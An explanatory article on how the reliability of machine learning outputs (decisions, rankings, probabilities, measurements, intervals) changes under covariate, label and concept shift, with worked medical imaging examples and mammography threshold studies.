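# How the reliability of AI outputs changes under distribution shift, by type of output

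## Output types, kinds of shift and what reliability means

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine learning model and the data it receives in use. A model's source conditions are those in which developers built and tested it, and its target conditions are those in which people use it. In medicine, for example, hospitals buy new scanners, clinics take in different patients, and medical societies revise diagnostic criteria, while the model stays the same. Its outputs then tend to become less reliable, in ways and at rates that depend on the kind of shift and the kind of output. The output can be a yes-or-no decision, a ranking, a probability, a number, an interval, a text or a series of actions. A model may still rank patients correctly, for instance, when its probabilities have become far too high or too low.

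### One model, several outputs

A neural network used to detect lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) in medical scans might compute a single number for each scan, called the score, which tends to be higher when disease is present. Three patients might get scores of 1.4, 0.2 and −3. These scores have no unit, and a doctor can't interpret them as they stand.

Sorting the patients by score gives a ranking, the order in which radiologists should review the scans. Only the order matters, so scores of 140, 20 and −300 would produce the same list.

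To turn scores into probabilities of disease, the developers fit a curve to past cases with known outcomes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a common choice, Platt scaling, which uses a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −2, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(2 − score)), which gives the three patients probabilities of 35%, 14% and 0.7%.

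A referral decision also needs a threshold. If the clinic refers everyone at 10% or above, the first two patients go to a specialist and the third goes home. On the raw score scale, 10% corresponds to about −0.2, so the patient with a score of 0.2 clears the threshold by only 0.4, a distance called the margin. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on the medical consequences of errors, not on a statistical optimum. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

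The same network also estimates the lesion's size, for example 14 mm, with an interval from 11 to 18 mm. Such intervals should contain the true size in 90% of cases. The size estimate isn't thresholded, so a small error that would leave the referral unchanged still alters the reported size. The same shift can therefore affect sizes and referrals differently.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

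Let x be the scan and y the outcome, disease or no disease. Then p(x) describes how common each sort of scan is, and p(y) how common the disease is, its prevalence. The probability of disease given a particular scan is p(y|x), and p(x|y) describes how common each sort of scan is among people with the disease and among people without it. The joint distribution of scans and outcomes can be written as p(y|x)·p(x) or as p(x|y)·p(y), and *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) defines the kinds of shift by which factor changes.

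In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, if the hospital starts to serve a retirement community, more of its scans will show older bodies, but the probability of disease given a particular scan will not change.

In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, a model might move from a hospital where 20% of patients have a disease to a screening clinic where 5% do. Diseased tissue looks the same in both places but is less common at the clinic. Zhang and colleagues recommend assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

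In concept shift, the relation p(y|x) changes. For example, a new guideline might raise the size at which a nodule counts as a positive finding from 6 to 8 mm. A 7 mm nodule would then change from positive to negative even though the image is the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this annotation shift. Their examples are hospitals that use different grading scales, or trainees labelling in one place and senior radiologists in another. They see no clear remedy other than explicit assumptions or relabelling. Even a single annotator's labels can drift over time, according to *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024).

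*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes concept shift as a change in p(y|x), but label shift changes p(y|x) too. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a given scan scale with the odds of disease in the clinic as a whole. If a scan indicates a 30% chance of disease at 20% prevalence, the same scan indicates about an 8% chance at 5% prevalence. Under label shift, the new prevalence accounts for the whole change, so anyone who knows the prevalence can correct for it. Knowing the prevalence is not enough to correct for concept shift, such as a new diagnostic criterion.

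New scanners fit this scheme badly, and papers classify them differently. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts them as a common cause of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, acquisition shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* lists scanner differences under conditional shift, a change in p(x|y). The disagreement is partly substantive. If healthy tissue looks as bright on the new scanner as diseased tissue did on the old one, the same pixel values now correspond to a different probability of disease, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

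Shifts can also occur together. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built a method that tries to distinguish covariate shift, prevalence shift and mixtures of the two in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They argue that detecting a shift is not enough, because the right remedy depends on its type.

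### Errors and how to measure them

| Output | What counts as an error | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision (refer or not) | A diseased patient sent home, or a healthy one referred | Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision |
| Count (diseased patients this month) | A total that is too high or too low | Absolute or percentage error of the total |
| Ranking (order of review) | A healthy patient placed above a diseased one | AUC |
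| Probability (of disease) | Disease more or less frequent than the stated probability | Calibration plot, ECE |
| Number (lesion size) | Distance between the estimate and the true size | Mean absolute error, mean squared error |
| Interval (range of sizes) | A true size outside the range | Coverage, read together with width |
| Location in an image | A lesion missed, misplaced or badly outlined | Share of lesions found, overlap of outlines |
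| Text (a written report) | A false or unsupported statement, or an important omission | Share of answers that graders accept as correct |
| Action sequence (ordering tests, booking a visit) | A failed task, or a harmful step on the way | Task success rate over repeated runs, rate of violations |

A real example of the measures for decisions comes from ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had a malignant tumour.

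Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system decides correctly, here 79%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that it flags (95%), and specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged (64%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive (72%), which is what a doctor with a flagged case wants to know. Using the number of flags as a count of malignant tumours would have given a total 144 too high, although the model misclassified 184 women, because the missed tumours partly offset the false flags.

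Discrimination is how well scores separate positive from negative cases. AUC measures it as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, even though every woman's probability would then be far below the threshold for advanced surgery.

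Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 30 in 100 patients given a 30% probability of disease should turn out to have it. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. It is the average gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency across groups of cases with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size. If 80 patients get 10% and 16 of them are ill, while 20 patients get 60% and 10 of them are ill, both gaps are ten percentage points and the ECE is 0.10. The ECE doesn't show that the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high, and it can change with the choice of groups, which is partly why Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot.

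For lesion sizes, mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated and true sizes. Mean squared error averages the squares of those distances, so a few large errors dominate it. Errors of 1, 1 and 10 mm give a mean absolute error of 4 mm and a mean squared error of 34 mm². Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value, and it should be 90% for a 90% interval. Coverage should be reported with interval width, because an interval from 0 to 200 mm would cover practically every lesion but give no useful estimate of its size.

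Locations are hard to fit in one row because finding an object and outlining it call for different measures. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes classifying a whole image, finding objects in it and outlining them pixel by pixel, and warns that researchers often use an outlining measure for a finding problem. The usual outlining measure, the Dice coefficient, is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If a patient has one lesion of 1,000 pixels and another of 20, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one still scores 0.99.

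### What "reliable" means for each output

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same, and a distribution shift is a change in them. The definition of failure depends on the type of output.

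A referral decision is reliable if it is right often enough, given how much harm each kind of mistake does. A numerical estimate may only need to be right on average. Size estimates that are 3 mm too high on one scan and 3 mm too low on the next are fine for calculating the average lesion size in a hospital, but useless for judging whether one tumour has grown by 2 mm. A probability of 30% for one patient cannot be right or wrong, since the patient either has the disease or does not. Probabilities and intervals can instead be calibrated, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches how often errors occur. *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this standard even to inputs very unlike the training data. The National Academies likewise want calibration to hold for data that arrive after deployment, which is harder than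 passing a test on the developers' own data. Conformal prediction builds intervals with guaranteed coverage, but the guarantee rests on assumptions that a shift can break.

None of these properties implies the others. A model that gives every patient a probability of 20% in a hospital with 20% prevalence is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. ADNEX, which was built on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, had the opposite problem when it was evaluated on patients recruited between 2015 and 2019. It ranked them well, but its probabilities were too low, and 23% more tumours were malignant than those probabilities implied. When Van Calster and colleagues refitted the mapping from score to probability, calibration improved and the ranking stayed the same, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell because the gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. Since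 a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the fall in accuracy seems a poor reason to keep the old probabilities.

For action sequences, reliability also includes repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent is a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a success rate of 50% and a consistency of 0. Another that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest has the same success rate but a consistency of 1, so a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

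### Why no model is reliable under every shift

Suppose the scans stay the same but every label flips, so that scans that used to mean disease now mean health, and vice versa. Then p(x) is unchanged and p(y|x) becomes 1 − p(y|x). Zhang and colleagues make the argument with photographs of cats and dogs. A model with 95% accuracy now has 5%, an AUC of 0.91 becomes 0.09, and 70% of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk of disease turn out to have it. No check on the incoming scans could detect the shift, because the scans haven't changed. A complete flip is unrealistic in a hospital, but a revised diagnostic criterion flips the labels for a small share of cases.

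Any claim of reliability under shift needs an assumption about what stays fixed. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even with complete knowledge of the source data and the target inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target conditions unless the assumptions single out one possible p(y|x) there. Assuming covariate shift does this, provided that every sort of input in the target conditions also occurs in the source conditions. Learning a new classifier can fail even when covariate shift holds and the two sets of inputs are close by a standard measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects theorems in which, under these conditions, the learner can with high probability end up with a classifier that is wrong more than half the time.

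Garg and colleagues also show that the same unlabelled data can fit two kinds of shift with different error rates. Suppose that 20% of patients at the source hospital have the disease, that 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a suspicious-looking scan, and that the model refers every patient with such a scan. Suspicious scans then make up 26% of the total at the hospital, but suppose they make up 14% at a new clinic. If this is label shift, the 90% and 10% rates still hold, so 5% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the model errs on 10% of scans, and 32% of the patients it refers are ill. If it is covariate shift, the chance of disease for a given scan result is unchanged, so the model errs on 6.6% of scans, and 69% of the patients it refers are ill. The scans alone are not enough to determine which shift occurred, but confirmed diagnoses from the new clinic could be.

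## Why a decision can survive an error that spoils a number

The same error in a model's scores can make one output wrong and leave another unchanged. The three patients in the earlier example had scores of 1.4, 0.2 and −3, and the clinic refers anyone whose score is above about −0.2 to a specialist. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 0.5. The stated probabilities of disease fall from 35%, 14% and 0.7% to 25%, 9% and 0.4%, so if all three were right before, they are all wrong now. Only the decision about the second patient changes. That patient was above the threshold by a margin of 0.4, which is smaller than the error, and is no longer referred. The first patient had a margin of 1.6 and is still referred, and the third was already below the threshold.

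An error changes a yes-or-no decision only if it moves the score across the threshold, so it must be towards the threshold and larger than the score's distance from it. When the output is the number itself, it is always wrong by the full error. How much an error harms decisions therefore depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold, which depends as much on the patients as on the model.

### A scanner that reads too high

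Suppose true lesion sizes follow a normal distribution. If we measure them in standard deviations from the average, an average lesion has size 0 and about 2.3% of lesions are larger than 2. The model measured sizes perfectly on the old scanner, but the new scanner adds 0.5 to every reading.

Every reported size is now wrong by 0.5. The ranking hasn't changed, since all the readings moved together, but it would change if only some of the patients went through the new scanner. Some decisions are wrong, and how many depends on the cutoff. If the clinic refers every patient whose lesion is larger than the median, it wrongly refers the 19% of patients whose true size is between −0.5 and 0. If it refers only patients with lesions larger than 2, it wrongly refers only the 4.4% whose true size is between 1.5 and 2.

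That 4.4% matters to the patients the model flags. Out of 10,000 patients, about 228 have lesions larger than 2, but the model flags 668, so 440 of the referrals are unnecessary and precision falls from 100% to 34%. With an offset of −0.5, the model flags only the 62 patients whose lesions are actually larger than 2.5. It misses 73% of the patients with lesions larger than 2, yet its accuracy is 98.3%, higher than with the positive offset.

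For a small offset, the share of decisions that change is roughly the offset multiplied by the density of cases at the threshold. The density of the standard normal distribution is 0.40 at the median and 0.054 at 2, so an offset of 0.1 changes about 4% of decisions if the threshold is at the median and about 0.5% if it is at 2. The share can also change if the patients change but the scanner doesn't. Suppose the clinic starts to receive sicker patients, whose lesions have an average size of 2 and the same spread as before. The threshold of 2 is then their median, so the offset of 0.5 makes 19% of decisions wrong instead of 4.4%, even though the error in the reported sizes is still 0.5.

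### A scanner that shrinks every reading

Now suppose that the new scanner reduces every reading to a tenth of its true value. Lesions larger than average still get positive readings and smaller ones still get negative readings, so every decision made with a threshold at 0 is right. The ranking is also perfect. But the size estimates are badly wrong. A lesion two standard deviations above the average appears to be only 0.2 standard deviations above it, and the mean squared error is 0.81. A model that ignored the scans and reported the average size for everyone would have a mean squared error of 1, so using the scans removes only 19% of the error.

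The decisions survive here because the threshold is 0, the one value that shrinking doesn't change. With a threshold of 2, the model would flag a lesion only if its true size were above 20, so it would miss practically every positive case. Whether a decision survives therefore depends on both the error and the threshold, and a clinic that changes its threshold may start getting wrong decisions from the same model.

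In both examples, someone who knew about the error could still recover the exact sizes from the readings, by subtracting 0.5 to correct the offset or multiplying by ten to correct the shrinkage. But a hospital that used a threshold of 0 and checked only its referrals would see no errors after the shrinkage, so it would have no reason to look for a correction.

### Bounded and unbounded loss

A loss function assigns a penalty to each error. For decisions, the penalty is usually 0 if the decision is right and 1 if it is wrong, so no case can add more than 1 to the total. The absolute or squared error of a size estimate has no upper limit. The table shows what happens in the scanner example as the offset grows.

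| Offset | Wrong decisions, threshold at the median | Wrong decisions, threshold at 2 | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 4.4% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 34.1% | 13.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 97.6% | 5 | 25 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 50 | 2,500 |

Once the offset reaches 5, the model flags nearly everyone, so a larger offset can hardly make the decisions worse, though the size estimates keep getting worse. The harm to the decisions is bounded but can still be large. With a threshold of 2, almost 98% of the decisions are wrong.

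The difference matters most when a shift produces a few extreme errors. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and makes a single error of 100 standard deviations, perhaps because one scan had the wrong units. That error adds 10 to the mean squared error but at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of wrong decisions. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off from earlier work on regression, the prediction of numbers. A model that uses every available input risks unbounded error in the target conditions. Restricting it to inputs whose relation to the outcome stays fixed makes it robust, but may discard useful information.

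The loss for a number can also be capped, because the cap depends on the loss function and not strictly on the output type. If a surgeon only cares whether a reported size is within 2 mm of the truth, a 50 mm error is no worse than a 3 mm one.

### From errors in probabilities to errors in decisions

In the scanner examples the model's errors were known exactly, but statisticians have also derived more general results. These are mostly for plug-in classifiers, which estimate the probability of disease and predict disease if the estimate is at least one half. Even a classifier that used the true probabilities would make some mistakes, since 40% of patients with a 60% probability of disease are healthy. Statisticians therefore study the excess error, which is the classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible error rate.

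Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, start from the standard result that a classifier's excess error is at most twice the mean absolute error of its estimated probabilities. To see why, suppose a patient's true probability of disease is 60%. Saying yes is wrong 40% of the time and saying no is wrong 60% of the time, so saying no adds 20 percentage points of error, twice the distance from 60% to 50%. But the classifier says no only if its estimate is below 50%, and then the estimate is off by more than 10 points. The added error is therefore never more than twice the error in the estimate, and averaging over all patients gives the bound. If the probabilities are off by 5 points on average, the error rate of the decisions is at most 10 points above the lowest possible.

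The bound is only an upper limit, so decisions can be good even when the probability estimates are poor. Suppose half the patients have a true probability of 90% and the other half 10%, while the model gives them 55% and 45%. The estimates are off by 35 points, so the bound allows an excess error of up to 70 points, yet every decision is still the best possible one.

The proof applies to errors from any source. Audibert and Tsybakov use the bound to study estimation error, which remains because a model has learned from a limited sample of the same population it will be tested on. But the proof considers each patient separately, so the bound also holds after a distribution shift, as long as both the true probabilities and the average over patients come from the target conditions. The bound can't be used to measure how large the errors in the probabilities have become.

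The factor of two comes from treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, gives the best threshold for mistakes of unequal harm as the harm of a false yes divided by the sum of the two harms. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, this comes to 1/(1 + 9), the 10% threshold used earlier. In the argument above, the sum of the harms, here 10, then replaces the factor of 2. Probabilities that are off by 5 points on average can therefore do at most as much harm as half an unnecessary operation per patient, a far weaker reassurance than when both mistakes are equally bad.

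### What a gap around the threshold buys

The bound of twice the average error is pessimistic when few patients have probabilities near the threshold. Audibert and Tsybakov express this with a margin condition, which limits the share of cases whose true probability is within t of one half (excluding those exactly at one half) to at most C·t^α, for some constants C and α. "Margin" here means the distance between the true probability and one half, not between a score and its threshold. A larger α means cases become scarce more quickly near one half, and α = 0 assumes nothing.

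If no estimated probability is off by more than ε, the margin condition implies that at most a share C·ε^α of the decisions differ from the best ones (again leaving out exact ties), and that the excess error is at most 2C·ε^(1+α). The exponent is higher for the excess error because the decisions that change are those for which the two answers were nearly equally good. For example, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share within t of one half is 2t, so C is 2 and α is 1. If no estimate is off by more than 5 percentage points, at most 10% of decisions change, and the excess error is at most 1 percentage point. Without the margin condition, the bound on the excess error would be 10 points.

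In the most favourable case, no true probability lies within a certain distance of one half. If every estimate is off by less than that distance, the decisions are exactly as good as they would be with perfect probabilities. If some estimates are off by more, the excess error is at most the share of cases in which this happens.

These results explain why decisions can improve faster than probabilities as a model sees more data. One setting that Audibert and Tsybakov cover has two input variables, a fairly smooth relation between inputs and outcome, and α = 1. Their formulas imply that, in this setting, a thousand times more training data cuts the guaranteed limit on the probability error to about a tenth and the limit on the excess error to about a hundredth. The formulas assume that the added data comes from the same population, so more scans from the old scanner would not correct an offset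 in the new one.

The margin condition can also fail under shift. It depends on where patients lie relative to the decision threshold, so it weakens when a clinic begins to receive more borderline cases, even if the model's probabilities are as accurate as before. Checking for a gap around the threshold at the source hospital therefore does not establish that one exists at the new clinic.

### Why biased probabilities can classify well

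Friedman asked why very simple methods often classify as well as sophisticated ones. Naive Bayes, for example, treats the input variables as independent within each class. Its probability estimates are often very poor, particularly when there are many input variables, but its decisions are frequently competitive with those of sophisticated methods.

He imagines training a method many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same population, and looking at the probabilities it assigns to one patient. Bias is the gap between the true probability and the average estimate, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. The expected squared error of the probability is the bias squared plus the variance. The accuracy of the decision depends instead on how often the estimate falls on the wrong side of one half.

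Suppose a patient's true probability is 70%. A simple method gives estimates that average 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a more flexible one gives estimates that average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The flexible method estimates the probability more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0116. Yet if the estimates follow a normal distribution, as Friedman assumes, they fall below the 50% decision threshold in 2.3% of training runs for the flexible method and only 0.6% for the simple one. The simple method's 10-point bias still leaves its average estimate above the threshold, and its low variance keeps nearly all its estimates above it too.

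But lower variance makes decisions worse when the average estimate is on the wrong side. If a method's estimates for this patient average 45%, the method makes the worse decision in 69% of training runs when the standard deviation is 10 points, and in over 99% when it is 2 points.

Friedman's theory concerns estimation error, because it assumes that the training samples and future cases come from a single, unchanging system. Its logic still suggests that a shift does no harm to a stable model's decisions if it moves the probabilities without taking them across the threshold. By the same logic, if the shift takes them across the threshold for some group of patients, the model will be consistently wrong about that group, and retraining on another sample from the source hospital will reproduce the error.

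### Models that can classify but not measure

Training alone can produce the same pattern as the shrunken scanner readings. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) studied linear models with more input features than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, and they analysed the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In their model, a single feature determines the true number, and the class is the sign of that number. The features follow a normal distribution, and the training and test data come from the same distribution, so this too is a theory of estimation error.

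Two quantities describe what the trained model has learned. Survival, S, is the fraction of the true feature's weight that the model has kept. Contamination, K, is the standard deviation of the noise that irrelevant features add to its output. On a scale where the true number has variance 1, the errors are

- squared error of the number = (1 − S)² + K²
- share of wrong classes = 1/2 − (1/π)·arctan(S/K)

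An accurate number requires S close to 1 and K close to 0, but a correct class only requires K to be small compared with S. The shrunken scanner has S = 0.1 and K = 0, which gives a squared error of 0.81 and no wrong classes. Adding noise of K = 0.01 barely changes the squared error but makes 3.2% of the classes wrong. Squared error alone therefore does not determine the number of wrong decisions. Random noise with S = 1 and K = 0.5 produces a squared error of 0.25, the same as the scanner offset of 0.5, but with the cutoff at the median, the noise makes 15% of decisions wrong and the offset makes 19% wrong.

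Muthukumar and colleagues then worked out what happens as the number of training examples, n, grows and the number of features grows faster. In one of their settings there are n^1.5 features (about 12,000 for 529 examples). A group of √n favoured features, which includes the true one, accounts for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. If q is below 0.5, the squared error and the share of wrong classes both go to zero. If q is between 0.5 and 0.75, the share of wrong classes still goes to zero, but the squared error approaches 1, which is no better than always answering zero. In this range the fraction of the true weight that the model keeps goes to zero, but contamination goes to zero faster. If q is above 0.75, the model fails at both tasks, and its classes are no better than random guesses.

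The gap depends on Muthukumar and colleagues' threshold being at zero. As with the scanner, shrinkage would spoil decisions made at any other threshold. The gap doesn't come from using one training method for classes and another for numbers. They prove that with enough excess features, a support vector machine, a standard method for training classifiers, arrives at exactly the same weights as a least-squares fit to the class labels.

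LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025), in *Task Shift*, asked whether a model trained only on classes can predict numbers. A hospital might attempt this by training a model on labels that mark each lesion as above or below a size cut-off, then treating the model's raw output as a size. But the labels contain no scale. If every lesion were twice as far from the cut-off, every label would stay the same, and so would the trained model.

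They prove that the model gets the numbers right only if the true values have a variance of 2/π, or about 0.64. Otherwise it rescales them, and even under the best conditions the factor is √(2/π) divided by the standard deviation of the true values. If the lesions' distances from the cut-off have a standard deviation of 8 mm, the model reports about a tenth of each distance, as with the shrunken scanner. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, far more features than examples, and a true relation that depends on only a few of the features. They also analyse relations that depend on many features, under further simplifying assumptions, and again find that the switch to numbers fails.

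The shrinkage has a regular structure, however, so it can be corrected. If the variance of the true numbers is known, multiplying by a constant can be enough. Otherwise, one can use the largest weights in the classifier to identify the features that matter, then refit their weights on a small set of cases with measured numbers. If there are two such features, two noise-free measurements suffice in theory. With noisy measurements, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of cases. The inputs stay the same here and only the requested output changes, so this isn't distribution shift in the usual sense. The scan-reading model's good referral decisions are no evidence that its scores can serve as measurements, but a few lesions of known size could do much to make them usable.

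### When a small drift does more harm through the decision

For small errors, however, decisions are often not the safer output. In the first row of the table above, an offset of 0.1 produces a mean squared error of 0.01, while 4% of the decisions at the median are wrong. Halving the offset would halve the share of wrong decisions but cut the squared error to a quarter, so squared error shrinks faster than decision errors as drift gets smaller.

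A measurement error changes more decisions when many cases are close to the threshold. Suppose a follow-up clinic monitors small nodules whose sizes have a mean of 6 mm and a standard deviation of 1 mm, and sends everyone with a nodule above 6 mm for further tests. If the scanner reads 0.3 mm too high, the sizes are still accurate enough for most purposes, but 12% of the decisions are wrong.

Whether the sizes or the decisions do more harm depends on how bad each kind of error is, measured on a common scale. Suppose that an error of one standard deviation in a reported size does one unit of harm, that smaller errors do proportionally less, and that each wrong decision does W units. A small offset of b standard deviations then does b units of harm per patient through the sizes, and about W·b times the density at the threshold through the decisions. With the threshold at the median, the decisions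 do more harm if W is above 2.5. With a threshold of 2, where cases are sparse, W has to exceed about 18. A false positive that leads to an operation could easily do that much harm. At that threshold, even an offset of 0.1 gives 60 false positives per 10,000 patients alongside the 228 true ones, so about one in five of the operations would be unnecessary.

The harm from a changed decision depends on what the threshold represents. If it reflects how bad each of the two mistakes is, referral and no referral have nearly the same expected loss for patients close to it, so a small drift changes decisions that hardly mattered. This is why the excess error under the margin condition is so much smaller than the share of changed decisions. The nodule example counts every change as a full error because it treats the 6 mm cut-off as the truth. A patient with a 5.9 mm nodule is medically almost the same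 as one with a 6.1 mm nodule, so the 12% probably overstates the medical harm. The share of changed decisions doesn't overstate the harm where the consequences do jump at the cut-off, as with eligibility for a treatment or an insurance payment.

People can also cause the crowding. Góis and colleagues study strategic classification, in which people who know how a classifier works change their own data to be accepted, such as on a loan application. Rejected applicants who can do so make the easiest change that gets them accepted, which puts them right at the threshold. The model itself causes this distribution shift. If the classifier uses inputs that merely correlate with repayment, such as education in their example, applicants can improve those inputs without becoming more likely to repay, and the classifier accepts people who will default.

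Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier restricted to causes of repayment, such as income, can classify every applicant correctly once they have adapted. The classifier is too strict at first, with a threshold so high that anyone who reaches it will repay whatever their unobserved circumstances. The proof requires that the outcome improve steadily with the causal inputs and that every uncertain applicant be able to reach the threshold. The gap between the threshold and the applicants whose repayment is uncertain protects these decisions, but not against errors in the inputs. If a new reporting system recorded everyone's income slightly too low, the classifier would reject all the applicants who had only just reached the threshold.

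## Yes-or-no decisions and the counts made from them

Developers use cases with known outcomes to choose a decision system's threshold and measure the resulting sensitivity and specificity. A clinic that buys the system usually keeps the threshold and relies on those two rates. In daily use, the staff instead notice how many patients the system flags, how many of those turn out to be ill, and how much checking the flags cause. All three depend on the patients as well as the model, so they can change a great deal even when the system stays the same.

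### Precision and the number of alarms

Suppose the referral model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and two clinics with 10,000 patients each differ only in disease prevalence. This is label shift, so both rates are the same at both clinics.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 450 | 495 |
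| All patients flagged | 1,350 | 585 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most patients are healthy at both clinics and the model flags 5% of the healthy ones. The number of true alarms falls by 90%. Doctors examine 1.5 flagged patients for each case they find at the first clinic and 6.5 at the second.

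The odds that a flagged patient is ill equal the odds of disease in the clinic multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 18 here. At 10% prevalence the odds are 18 × 1/9, or two ill patients for each healthy one flagged. At 1% they are 18 × 1/99, or about two ill patients for every eleven healthy ones. To restore precision to 67% at the second clinic without losing sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

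Accuracy rises slightly at the second clinic even though the alarms have become much less useful. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of ill and healthy patients. It rises because the model does better on healthy patients, who make up a larger share of patients at the second clinic. A system that never flagged anyone would be more accurate there than the model, at 99%, but would find no disease.

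By Bayes' rule, a score at the old threshold meant a 10% chance of disease at the first clinic but means a 1% chance at the second. Anyone who keeps that threshold is acting as if a missed cancer were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, up from nine times at the first clinic.

### The same threshold at a new site

Sensitivity and specificity can also change if the scans themselves look different. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened with Google's system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). They set its thresholds on historical data, mostly from 2016, and from November 2023 ran it on new patients at two London screening services, without letting the results affect anyone's care.

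In an earlier test on 115,973 old mammograms from five British services, the system had flagged 6.5% of women. In its first weeks in London it flagged 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Nearly all the extra flags must have been false alarms, because screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women, and even a doubling of prevalence would have added less than one percentage point to the share flagged. Specificity had therefore fallen. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so the system still ranked breasts with cancer above those without, but its threshold was too low for the new mammograms.

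Kelly and colleagues suggest that newer scanners and a different mix of cases contributed. In the old data, the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned with a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned with its predecessor. After about two weeks, they raised the thresholds. Because they didn't yet have the final diagnoses, they aimed for an alarm rate at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. The first reader flagged 4.7% at both, so the second service still missed the target. Alarm rates are attractive for monitoring because they are available immediately, but they can't be used to tell whether the alarms removed by a higher threshold were false or were for real cancers.

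A different scanner can also lower the scores. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. A threshold of 23 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity over the whole set. The researchers then looked for the best threshold for each make of scanner.

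| Scanner | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Own threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 76.9% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 95.4% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

The system missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips scans, although alarms or accuracy alone would suggest that it worked best on that scanner. About 95% of its decisions there were right, compared with about 77% on the Siemens scanner. Lowering the threshold to 16 caught four of the 12 missed cancers. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may need a separate threshold for each device, or may have to stop using the system on some devices. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because there were only 35 cancers and they chose the separate thresholds on the same scans they used to evaluate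 them.

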